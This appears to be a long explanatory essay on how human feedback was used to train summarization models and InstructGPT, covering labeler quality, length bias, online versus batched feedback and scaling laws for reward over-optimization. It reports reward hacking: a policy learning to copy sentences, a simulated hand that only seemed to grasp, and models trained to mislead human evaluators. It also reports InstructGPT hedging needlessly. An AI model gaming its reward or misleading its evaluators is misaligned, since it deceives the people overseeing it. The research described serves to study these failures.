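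This doesn't explain why labelers preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary for 97% of posts and 89% of articles. The OpenAI researchers disagreed, finding the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Their second explanation was that labelers wanted to work quickly and had settled on the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". Spotting a copied sentence is faster than checking a paraphrase, which requires reading the text closely.

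The labelers were rewarding copying, which the researchers hadn't asked for. Evaluators had also approved of OpenAI's simulated robot hand when it only appeared to grasp an object, but they thought the grasp was real. The copying, however, was visible to anyone who compared a summary with its post.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes a closer counterpart to the robot hand. Training on a learned reward raised people's approval of a model's answers by 9.4% in one question-answering test and 14.3% in programming, but barely made the answers more correct. People also accepted wrong answers more often after the training, and some did so with complete confidence.

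### How quality control missed it

In 2019, Scale AI tested labelers with questions that contained summaries from the untuned GPT-2. These questions looked just like the real ones at the start of training, but as the policy changed, a labeler could tell them apart. They also contained few copied sentences, so they were poorly suited to catching a labeler who relied on copying to judge summaries.

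The need for quick answers made this worse. The policy trained while labelers worked, so they had to respond within about 30 minutes. By the time Scale identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had finished.

They measured agreement afterwards on 100 questions from each of two tasks, as the chance that two people picked the same text out of four.

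| Who answered | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

According to the paper's main text, researchers and labelers agreed 46% of the time on Reddit summaries, but its table gives 46% as the rate of agreement between two labelers. The table is probably right because it lists each rate separately with its margin of error.

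On Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with one another somewhat more than they agreed with the researchers. The labelers may have shared a habit that the researchers lacked, although the margins of error are wide. These questions also used only the untuned model's summaries, so they don't measure how far apart the two groups were once the policy had begun to copy.

The researchers' warning about evaluating a policy with the labelers who trained it therefore matters especially here. The 96% shows that the policy had learned what the labelers would choose. A game score would have exposed the problem in Atari, but summarization had no score, so the researchers had to read the summaries themselves and notice that they disagreed with the labelers.

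### A second attempt, with closer contact

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), several of whom had worked on the 2019 paper, set out to fix this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They defined a good summary as one that they themselves judged to be good, and treated the labelers as applying that judgement for them. They could therefore count any disagreement with their own judgement as a labeler's error, and measure how often it happened.

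According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves, then discussed their disagreements with a few labelers before writing the instructions. New labelers went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so they had less reason to rush.

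Labelers also now compared two summaries instead of four. Before seeing the post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it. They then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. Between 10 and 20% of each labeler's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labelers and show them where they differed. The researchers also answered labelers' questions in a chat room, held office hours and made video calls. They sent out the comparisons in large batches between training runs, which left time for all this.

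On pairs of summaries from one of their supervised models, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because guessing now gives 50% instead of 25%. A rough correction is to rescale each figure so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1:

$$\frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

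For Reddit summaries, agreement between researchers and labelers rose from 0.17 in 2019 to 0.54 in 2020, while agreement among researchers barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.46. The task seems to have stayed about as ambiguous, but the labelers now judged summaries much as the researchers did. However, the 0.54, which corresponds to 77% agreement, comes from a favourable subset. The estimate across all the training answers is 73%, or 0.46 on the same scale.

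Some of the remaining disagreement among labelers was legitimate. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 worries that she'll cry while shopping for a wedding dress and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary said she had doubts about her bridal party and about trying on dresses, though she never quite expressed the latter. The other said only that she thought she would cry and offend her mother-in-law, which was accurate but left out most of the post. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second.

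### Better than the posters' own summaries

The new models had 1.3 or 6.7 billion adjustable weights, compared with 774 million in 2019. They learned first from summaries written by Reddit users, then from about 65,000 human comparisons. Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, and the larger model's about 70% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times the size of the smaller one, but trained only on the Reddit summaries, 43% of the time.

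Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the larger model a 7 45% of the time, compared with 20% for a supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries. The biggest improvement was in how much of the important information a summary covered. In one example, a man asks for advice before his first date, a bicycle trip to the beach. The supervised model left out that it was his first date, while the model trained on human answers included that, along with the cycling and his nerves.

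This claim is weaker than it may sound, because Reddit users often write their summaries carelessly. OpenAI said its models had probably not reached human-level performance, and the labelers still found inaccurate summaries.

The earlier objection about using the same labelers also applies to the 2020 paper. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *On learning to summarize*, a LessWrong post, that the people who supplied the training answers had apparently judged the final models as well. A model trained on someone's preferences is likely to please that person more than a model that wasn't. As a partial check, the researchers judged some of the final comparisons themselves, and they agreed with the labelers 73% of the time. So the labelers were probably not relying on a shortcut of their own this time. But the researchers had trained the labelers to share their taste, so the check can't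 show whether other readers would share it.

A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* asked whether training on ROUGE, the automatic measure, might work just as well. The published paper includes a test of this, in which the researchers generated many summaries of each post and kept the one that scored highest according to either ROUGE or a reward model. With ROUGE, quality stopped improving after fewer candidates, and at a much lower level, than with the reward model.

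### The advantage of being longer

Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write summaries close to the limit of 48 tokens. A longer summary can cover more, so this preference isn't necessarily a mistake, but it makes it hard to tell how much the models had improved at choosing what to include.

Stiennon and colleagues estimated the effect with a logistic regression on the labelers' choices. In essence, it adds a term for length to the Bradley-Terry formula:

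$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(q_A - q_B + c \log(\ell_A / \ell_B)\right)}}$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ measure the quality of the two models (or of a model and the human writers), $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $c$ is the strength of the preference for length. Setting the lengths equal leaves only the difference in quality. The larger model's win rate against human-written summaries then falls from about 70% to 65%. Length explains about a third of that model's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

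The preference for longer summaries was barely visible in people's answers. Hugging Face examined the published data in 2024 and found a median length of 32 tokens for the summaries labelers chose and 30 for those they rejected. Training pushed the policy much further toward long summaries, because it could earn slightly more reward by writing a longer summary of almost any post.

In other settings, length explains much more. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) replaced the learned reward with one based only on length and still got most of the improvement over supervised models on three tasks. They traced the problem mainly to reward models, which easily pick up a bias towards length from the preference data. The strict token limit in the 2020 study may have kept the effect smaller there.

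*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small extra model to learn how reward depends on response length, whereas some earlier corrections for length bias assumed the relationship was linear.

### News articles, without news training

The researchers next had the Reddit models summarise news articles, with no further training. The general text used in the models' initial training had included news, but nobody had judged any of their news summaries. Labelers rated the results from 1 to 7. The first four rows below cover models and writers that can be fairly compared on size, and the last two cover a separate model called T5 and simple copying.

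| News summaries from | Average length in characters | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit model, supervised only | 127 | 4.41 |
| Reddit model, trained on human answers | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised model trained on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| People | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, trained on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The model trained on human answers almost matched a model of the same size trained on news, though its summaries were little more than half as long. OpenAI reported that it would beat the human-written summaries at equal length. This correction for length is less reliable than the one for Reddit, because the model's summaries and the human-written ones seldom had similar lengths. Still, the large gain over the supervised Reddit model suggests that the model had learned something about summaries in general from the labelers'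 answers.

The last row shows that labelers preferred the article's first three sentences to the human-written summary, as they had in 2019. This time the researchers couldn't easily blame the labelers. In 20 of the 143 comparisons they sampled, labelers had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher. The human-written summary left out a key point in 13 of those 20, and included information that wasn't in the article in 10.

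The copied sentences probably scored higher because the summaries were "highlights" from the news sites, often written for someone who had already read the headline, which the dataset doesn't include. Even after a correction for length, the copied sentences scored slightly higher, 5.68 against 5.54. The researchers concluded that the labelers' ratings were reasonable.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) supports the labelers more strongly. It describes the human-written summaries in these datasets as extremely poor, and most automatic systems scored higher. So the 2019 labelers may have been partly right about news, even if some of them used a shortcut to judge the summaries. The 84% win rate on news is also weaker evidence that they were careless, since the policy was beating poor summaries.

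### What the reward model could recognise

Stiennon and colleagues tested whether their reward model could judge fine differences between summaries, or whether it only favored long or copied ones. They had labelers improve existing summaries with small edits. The reward model and a different group of labelers then compared each original summary with its edited version.

The larger reward model scored the improved version higher 84% of the time, and people preferred it 86% of the time. When the edit made the summary longer, both figures were 89%. When the edit made it shorter, people still preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time. The model's length bias appears again here, in a test where the correct answer is fairly clear.

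The reward model was very good at detecting changes in who did what to whom. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher 97% of the time. It also usually scored sentences in their original order higher than the same sentences shuffled. ROUGE is largely insensitive to shuffling.

The reward models made some odd mistakes. When comparing a post's title with the same title written twice, the larger model preferred the single title only 58% of the time, while the smaller one preferred it 85% of the time. Many posts in the training data ask for advice, and the researchers tried adding "What should I do?" to summaries from a part of Reddit where people describe embarrassing mistakes and don't ask for help. The smaller model preferred the version with the added question about two thirds of the time. It had apparently learned that good summaries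 often end with this question, but not when the question is appropriate.

On ordinary pairs, the larger reward model agreed with a labeler about as often as another labeler did. On news summaries, for which it had no human answers to train on, it agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, while labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on the supervised models' summaries, but no better than chance on the better summaries from the model trained on human answers.

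### Labels, starting point or size

The 2020 system improved on the 2019 one with better labels, larger models, a supervised start, batched questions and a cleaner set of posts. These changes were made together, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. One NeurIPS reviewer asked for a direct comparison with the 2019 system, which would have helped, but the published paper doesn't contain one. There is some evidence about the effect of each of the main changes.

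The most useful evidence that the labels improved comes from summaries made without a trained model, because better models can't explain a change in how labelers rated those. In 2019, labelers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. In 2020, labelers gave low ratings to simple methods that copied sentences from the posts.

The human-written summaries may explain part of this. The researchers had kept only those between 24 and 48 tokens long, and the ones they removed were worse on average, at least by the reward model's scores. But this alone seems unlikely to have overturned a 97% preference, so the labelers' new training and instructions probably explain much of it.

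Once the labels were reasonably good, small improvements mattered less. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the labelers who agreed with them least, the reward model didn't improve. Unsure answers were less useful than confident ones but still worth including. Taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one answer per comparison so that it could ask more questions.

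The supervised start explains most of the fall in copying. Ziegler and colleagues had already tried it in 2019 with the same pool of labelers, and copying dropped from 71% to 6% on Reddit and from 98% to 30% on news. The two starting models copied almost equally rarely on Reddit, and the supervised one copied twice as often on news, so a lower starting rate, which would have left less copying for the labelers to reward, doesn't explain the drop. The 2019 paper offers no other explanation.

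Starting from a supervised model changed what the policy wrote but did not solve the rest of the problem. The researchers found only 11 of the policy's 30 Reddit summaries accurate, and the 2019 labelers still preferred the copying model for 80% of the posts and 74% of the articles.

Human answers improved the policy much more than size alone did, since the 1.3-billion-weight model trained on them beat a supervised model ten times larger. Size seems more important for the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of answers raised its accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling its size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, enlarging the reward model from 774 million weights to 6.7 billion would add between five and six points with no new answers.

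Hugging Face's reproduction is the closest to a controlled test of model size, because it used the 2020 labels with three sizes of a different language model, Pythia. The reward model's accuracy rose from 63% with 1 billion weights to 67% with 2.8 billion and 69% with 6.9 billion. GPT-3.5 judged the final summaries in place of people, and it chose summaries from the best of the largest models over human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

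Two of the runs with the smallest model failed completely. Their policies wrote long strings of words without spaces, which the reward model scored highly and GPT-3.5 almost always rejected. So good labels aren't enough if the model learning from them is too weak. But OpenAI's model of a similar size had worked well with these labels, so the failures may also be due to differences in the starting model or the training settings.

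A comment under nostalgebraist's post offers a little informal evidence for the same view. The commenter had tried the 2019 method on music, choosing between tunes by their own taste. The method worked poorly, and label quality was hardly the problem, since nobody could know the commenter's preferences better. The commenter suspected that the reward model was too small to learn subtle preferences from so few answers.

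Later studies of news summaries found mixed results from instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* found that a small, tuned version of GPT-3 wrote more coherent and relevant summaries than the untuned version with 175 billion weights. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) compared 19 small models and found that most performed about the same with or without tuning, though the untuned ones were often more faithful to the facts. Instruction tuning can use demonstrations as well as people's comparisons, so neither result isolates the effect of the comparisons.

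Stiennon and colleagues' labelers spent thousands of hours choosing between summaries. They could have spent the same time writing good summaries for a supervised model to copy, but the researchers left out that comparison because it would have cost too much. The supervised models in the paper learned from summaries written by Reddit users, so some of the gap between 61% and 43% may come from the quality of those examples.

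## Why feedback had to continue during training

A reward model learns from people's answers about particular samples, and its predictions are reliable only for behaviour similar to those samples, but behaviour changes during training. A Pong player that missed every ball begins to return a few, and soon plays rallies unlike anything in the clips that people compared. Training also makes behaviour with a high predicted reward more common, including behaviour that scores well only because the reward model is wrong about it. If this continues long enough, the predicted reward keeps rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimization or reward hacking.

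The obvious remedy is to keep asking people about the policy's current behaviour. With *online* feedback, people answer questions continuously while the policy trains. With *batched* feedback, they answer a large set of questions, the policy trains against a fixed reward model, and then they answer another set about the policy's new behaviour. With *offline* feedback, they answer every question before the policy starts training. A reward model that is no longer trained on new answers is called *frozen*.

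### Games and simulated robots

Most of the questions in the 2017 experiments came during training, at an uneven rate. In Atari, the first 500 comparisons showed an untrained policy. The rate then fell to about half its initial level after 5 million frames and a tenth after 45 million. Christiano and colleagues wanted a usable reward model from the start, but also enough later answers to correct it as the policy reached new situations. The Atari reward model learned only from the latest 3,000 answers, so that old answers wouldn't outweigh new ones.

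"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested whether the later answers mattered by running a version of the method that asked all its questions at the beginning of training. This version did poorly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The labels were synthetic and contained no mistakes, so labeling errors can't have been the cause.

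Christiano and colleagues explained that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this could happen because an untrained player loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and hardly any won ones. A reward model could learn from them that missing the ball is bad, but not that getting it past the opponent is good, and it would then give an endless rally the highest possible reward.

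Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the most successful run in each game, after it had learned from all 6,800 labels. They then used it to train a new policy from scratch. Although the model had already learned from clips of good play, the new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the predicted reward rose dramatically while the score collapsed. The published curves show a single run for each of these games.

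The first policy had trained against the same reward model without collapsing, so training the reward model on good play evidently wasn't enough to prevent a collapse. A new policy explores the game differently and may find a mistake that the first one never exploited. If the labeler keeps giving feedback during training, such a mistake tends to get corrected, because the policy exploits it more and more often until the labeler sees clips of the exploit and rejects them. Ibarz and colleagues compared this to adversarial training, where a network learns from inputs chosen to fool it. With online feedback, they saw scores drop for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but they found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models.

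The drawback of continuing feedback is that the reward changes while the policy is being trained to maximise it. Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement learning algorithms that tolerate a changing reward. In the 2018 experiments, the policy learned partly from stored experience. The program saved that experience without rewards, and the reward model supplied them.

### Style and summaries

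Ziegler and colleagues expected the same problem in text and built an online system to deal with it. If the policy was to train on $N$ passages in all, the system required this many answers before passage $n$:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N_r - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of answers collected before training and $N_r$ is the total. By halfway through training, the labelers had to have given three quarters of the remaining answers. If they fell behind, training paused. The system retrained the reward model 19 times during training.

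For the style tasks, collecting feedback during training made no difference. Labelers were evenly split between a policy trained on 5,000 answers collected beforehand and one trained on 5,000 collected during training. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that this was because the style tasks needed so little data. The policy may also have drifted too little from the original model to matter, since the program held the drift near a target of 6 or 10 nats, while the summarization runs had a fixed penalty and no such target.

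When the online and offline policies were each trained with 60,000 answers, labelers preferred the online policy's summaries for 65% of the news articles. For Reddit posts, the figure is 71% in the paper's introduction but 64% in its table of results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The researchers noticed that the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate. On ROUGE, the automatic measure, the online policy scored about three points higher on news and barely higher on Reddit.

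These results are weaker than they look. Ziegler and colleagues said the ROUGE gap might be largely noise, because training runs vary a lot and repeating them with people was expensive, and they described the human comparisons as noisier still. On Reddit, the policy trained on 60,000 answers beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. The extra answers presumably did no harm, so chance can apparently produce a 60 to 40 split, and 64 to 36 isn't far from that. The labelers also liked copied sentences, so their votes may partly reflect which policy copied more.

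Still, the result agrees with the Atari experiments, which provide much better evidence. Both sets of summaries also came from labelers working under the same time pressure. The researchers initially assumed online collection would be crucial, so they required fast answers even for the offline runs.

### From continuous questions to batches

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that online feedback gave the best summaries, but said in the same paper that they would stop using it. Their system had to collect answers, train the reward model and train the policy at the same time, and a bug in any of the three broke the whole run. This also made it hard to change one part and see the effect. They often had to switch to offline training to find a bug, then switch back until the next one appeared. They had also let careless labeling through because they needed answers quickly.

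The researchers planned to use batches instead. People would compare samples from the starting model, the reward model would learn from their answers, and the policy would train with that reward model frozen. The process would then repeat with samples from the new policy. Labelers could take days over a batch if necessary. The researchers cited an earlier study of dialogue systems, which had found in simulation that online and batched training performed about equally well.

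Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in batches in 2020. They called this "offline", which is confusing because they went back to the labelers several times. They trained four generations of reward models on roughly 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons. They had no systematic plan for which models' summaries to include in each batch, and chose whatever seemed best at the time.

Labelers' standards can also change over a long project. To check for this, the researchers included some comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the human-written ones in most batches. The summaries didn't change, so if labelers had begun to choose one side more often, it would have meant that their standards had changed. How often they chose each side stayed about constant.

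While a policy trains between batches of answers, no new answers are available to correct the reward model. The KL penalty partly makes up for this by keeping the policy's text close to text that the reward model can score accurately. But the penalty only limits how far the policy's text can move. New answers make the reward model accurate on a wider range of text, so the policy can safely change more.

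### How far a policy could go in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues tested how hard they could optimize against a reward model before its scores became useless. They trained several policies against a third-generation reward model, each with a weaker penalty than the last, and had labelers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimization, they fell further and further short of what the reward model predicted. Eventually its scores became anti-correlated with people's preferences, so higher-scoring summaries tended to be worse.

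That reward model's training data helps explain this. Only about 2,600 of its 47,000 comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy had drifted just 1.8 nats from its starting point, compared with 250 nats for one of the policies in the test.

The next batch of questions focused on the gap. About 12,000 of the new comparisons included a summary from one of three policies that had been trained against the third-generation reward model and had drifted between 4 and 19 nats. The final policies, trained against the fourth generation, drifted 14 and 18 nats, roughly the largest drift that the labelers' comparisons now covered.

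### Measuring over-optimization with synthetic labels

Drawing such a curve accurately takes a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore returned to the method of the Atari experiments and used a program to answer the questions. The program was a reward model with 6 billion weights that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues treated its scores as the truth and called it the *gold* model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the response with the higher gold score. They then trained smaller reward models, the *proxies*, on 90,000 of these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion weights.

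The researchers optimized against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-$n$ involves no training, but it still shifts the distribution of responses, by a KL divergence of exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

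$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In these formulas, $\alpha$ measures how quickly optimization improves the responses at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly over-optimization then lowers the score. (This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty.) Each method has its own values, which depend on the proxy's size and how much data it learned from.

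Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 for best-of-$n$. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 2$, a divergence of 4 nats, where the gain is 1. This requires choosing among about 150 responses. The gain falls back to zero at $d = 4$, which requires about 24 million responses. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and the gain falls back to zero when $d$ is $e$ (about 2.7) times its value at the peak.

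The researchers had guessed the best-of-$n$ formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses (about 6 nats). It still fitted when they tested it with up to 60,000 (about 10 nats), which makes it more convincing than a formula fitted after seeing all the results.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, "A sponge" scored highest on a small proxy. Among 100, the top response was about a tornado, and it had a much higher proxy score than "A sponge" but a much lower gold score. Among 30,000, the top response described a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. Its gold score was slightly higher than that of "A sponge", so the gold model isn't a perfect judge of answers either.

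### Noise and unfamiliar text

Gao and colleagues also asked why the gold score falls at all. Random error in the proxy can't be the whole reason. Let $X$ be the true quality of a response, measured from its average, and let the proxy score be $X + Z$, where $Z$ is independent noise that averages zero. If both follow a bell curve, a response with a proxy score of $s$ has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

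If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of any gain in the proxy score reflects better quality, and the other half comes from picking responses whose errors happened to raise their scores. This is disappointing but harmless, because a response with a higher proxy score is still better on average.

Noise alone would not make quality fall. Gao and colleagues thought it fell mainly because the optimized responses no longer resembled the ones the proxy had learned from. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it past the point where more length helps. On this account, noise limits $\alpha$, while unfamiliar text is mostly responsible for $\beta$.

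Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so they withstood optimization better. More data generally helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted labels hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, but training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially. Larger proxies needed just as many comparisons as smaller ones to do noticeably better than chance, but the researchers warned that this finding contradicted other results at OpenAI and might be peculiar to their set-up.

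A larger policy didn't exploit the proxy more, though the comparison covered only two sizes. Gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better.

In these experiments, the KL penalty gave no better gold scores than stopping training early would have, although Gao and colleagues acknowledged that this may depend on the training settings. If the result holds, a penalty can keep a policy out of the region where the reward model fails, but only if researchers know where that region begins.

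### What more rounds should buy

The formula for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of what repeated feedback is worth. Suppose the policy travels a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. The total gain is then

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

which is $\beta d \log k$ more than a single round would give. New rounds help with the damage from unfamiliar text but do nothing about noise, since $\alpha$ stays the same. The benefit also grows slowly. Four rounds add $1.4\,\beta d$ and twenty add $3\,\beta d$. By this estimate, four generations of reward models, as in the 2020 project, get nearly half the benefit of the twenty that the online system of 2019 trained in each run. That makes batches look like a sensible compromise.

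The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues didn't test either assumption, and the formula must fail for very short rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later studied repeated rounds of collecting preferences, training a reward model and optimizing the policy, again with a large gold model in place of people.

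One kind of over-optimization can't be fixed by any number of feedback rounds. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels. They noted a second gap, between the labels and what people actually want, which their experiments couldn't capture. The simulated hand that only appeared to hold an object is an example of this second gap. The 2019 summarizer that copied whole sentences is probably another, since it received new answers throughout its training and those answers led it to copy.

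### What more answers should buy

Direct preference optimization and similar methods train no separate reward model, but they still over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also describes these methods. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Adding a correction for length changed the results but didn't remove the over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

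Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If you pick the best of $m$ such draws, it will be about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$ above average. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses, and nothing in it helps you choose among the rest, so $M$ limits how good a choice you can make. The divergence $K$ that you allow the policy sets a similar limit. Together they give a ceiling on the gain:

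$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The ceiling rises very slowly with more answers. As the number of comparisons $M$ grows from 600 to 300,000, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. The formula also suggests letting a policy drift by about $\log(pM)$ nats, which increases by only 2.3 nats for ten times as many answers. Less drift would waste some of the answers, and more would risk over-optimization.

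If we set $p$ to 1, the rule gives 8.5 nats for 5,000 answers and 11 nats for 65,000. The OpenAI researchers, who had no such rule, used targets of 6 and 10 nats with 5,000 answers and ended up at 14 and 18 with 65,000. The rough agreement may be a coincidence, since $p$ is unknown and reinforcement learning diverges further than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score it could reach with best-of-$n$, trying up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while one based on $\sqrt{M}$ accounted for 80% and a straight line for 57%. A curve based on plain $\log M$ did almost as well as the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$, at 99.0%, and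 the predicted form was clearly better only for the larger proxies. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels, although the fit was slightly worse.

They haven't yet tried the rule with human labels or in an actual training run. The proof also applies only to offline feedback, because it assumes that the comparisons are fixed in advance, without knowledge of which responses are good. Online feedback could do better, because an improved policy supplies better responses to compare.

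The Google DeepMind system needed only a tenth as many answers as an offline one, partly because it was updated frequently. But in those experiments, too, the answers came from a reward model rather than from people.

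## From summaries to chat assistants

By early 2022, OpenAI was using people's comparisons to train GPT-3 on whatever its customers asked for. Only about 4% of the requests were for summaries. Nearly half asked for a new piece of text, such as a story, and the others included questions, brainstorming and chat. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the resulting models InstructGPT. Their method had three steps:

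1. Labelers wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine responses, and a reward model learned from the rankings.
3. PPO trained the imitating model against the reward model on about 31,000 customer prompts.

A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, so labelers supplied many comparisons after reading only one prompt. But each response appears in eight of those pairs, and a reward model trained on the pairs as separate examples overfit in a single pass through the data. Ouyang and colleagues therefore processed all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged the usual Bradley-Terry loss over them.

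Most of the method came from the 2019 and 2020 papers. The reward model started from a language model, training applied a KL penalty to the policy on each token, and the researchers answered questions from about 40 contractors in a shared chat room. The range of tasks was new, as were the demonstrations that labelers wrote on request, since the 2020 models had imitated summaries that Reddit users had already written.

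Training against the reward model made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced this forgetting by mixing in some ordinary next-token training on the kind of text GPT-3 originally learned from, although the model stayed behind GPT-3 on a few tests. This worked better than a stronger KL penalty, which lowered the reward considerably and still didn't restore all of the lost performance.

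### What the comparisons added

Labelers preferred the full-sized InstructGPT, with 175 billion weights, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the full-sized GPT-3. These results reflect the combined effect of the demonstrations and the comparisons. Labelers also preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a full-sized model trained only on the demonstrations, so the comparisons did improve the model.

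The 2020 summarization paper left open whether people who hadn't helped train a model would also prefer its output. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a second group of labelers who supplied no training data, and they preferred the model to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. Both groups came from the same two hiring companies, so this didn't test the general public's preferences, but tastes peculiar to the first group are unlikely to explain the result.

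Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. The researchers explained that public collections favour tasks a program can score, such as classification. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. This supports the original argument for asking people questions, since most of what customers wanted had no formula for scoring it.

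InstructGPT also hedged too much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict the result accurately because too many factors were involved. The researchers suspected that the model had learned this habit from labelers, whom they had instructed to reward humility.

The InstructGPT researchers knowingly treated harmful requests inconsistently. Labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user when they supplied training answers, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned a different standard from the one the researchers cared about, and InstructGPT usually complied with harmful requests. When instructed to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3.

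Ouyang and colleagues are unusually frank about whose preferences the model learned. The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions. Customers supplied the prompts, so the labelers had to guess what each customer meant. The first people on OpenAI's waiting list for customers had been its own employees.

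### Helpful and harmless in one model

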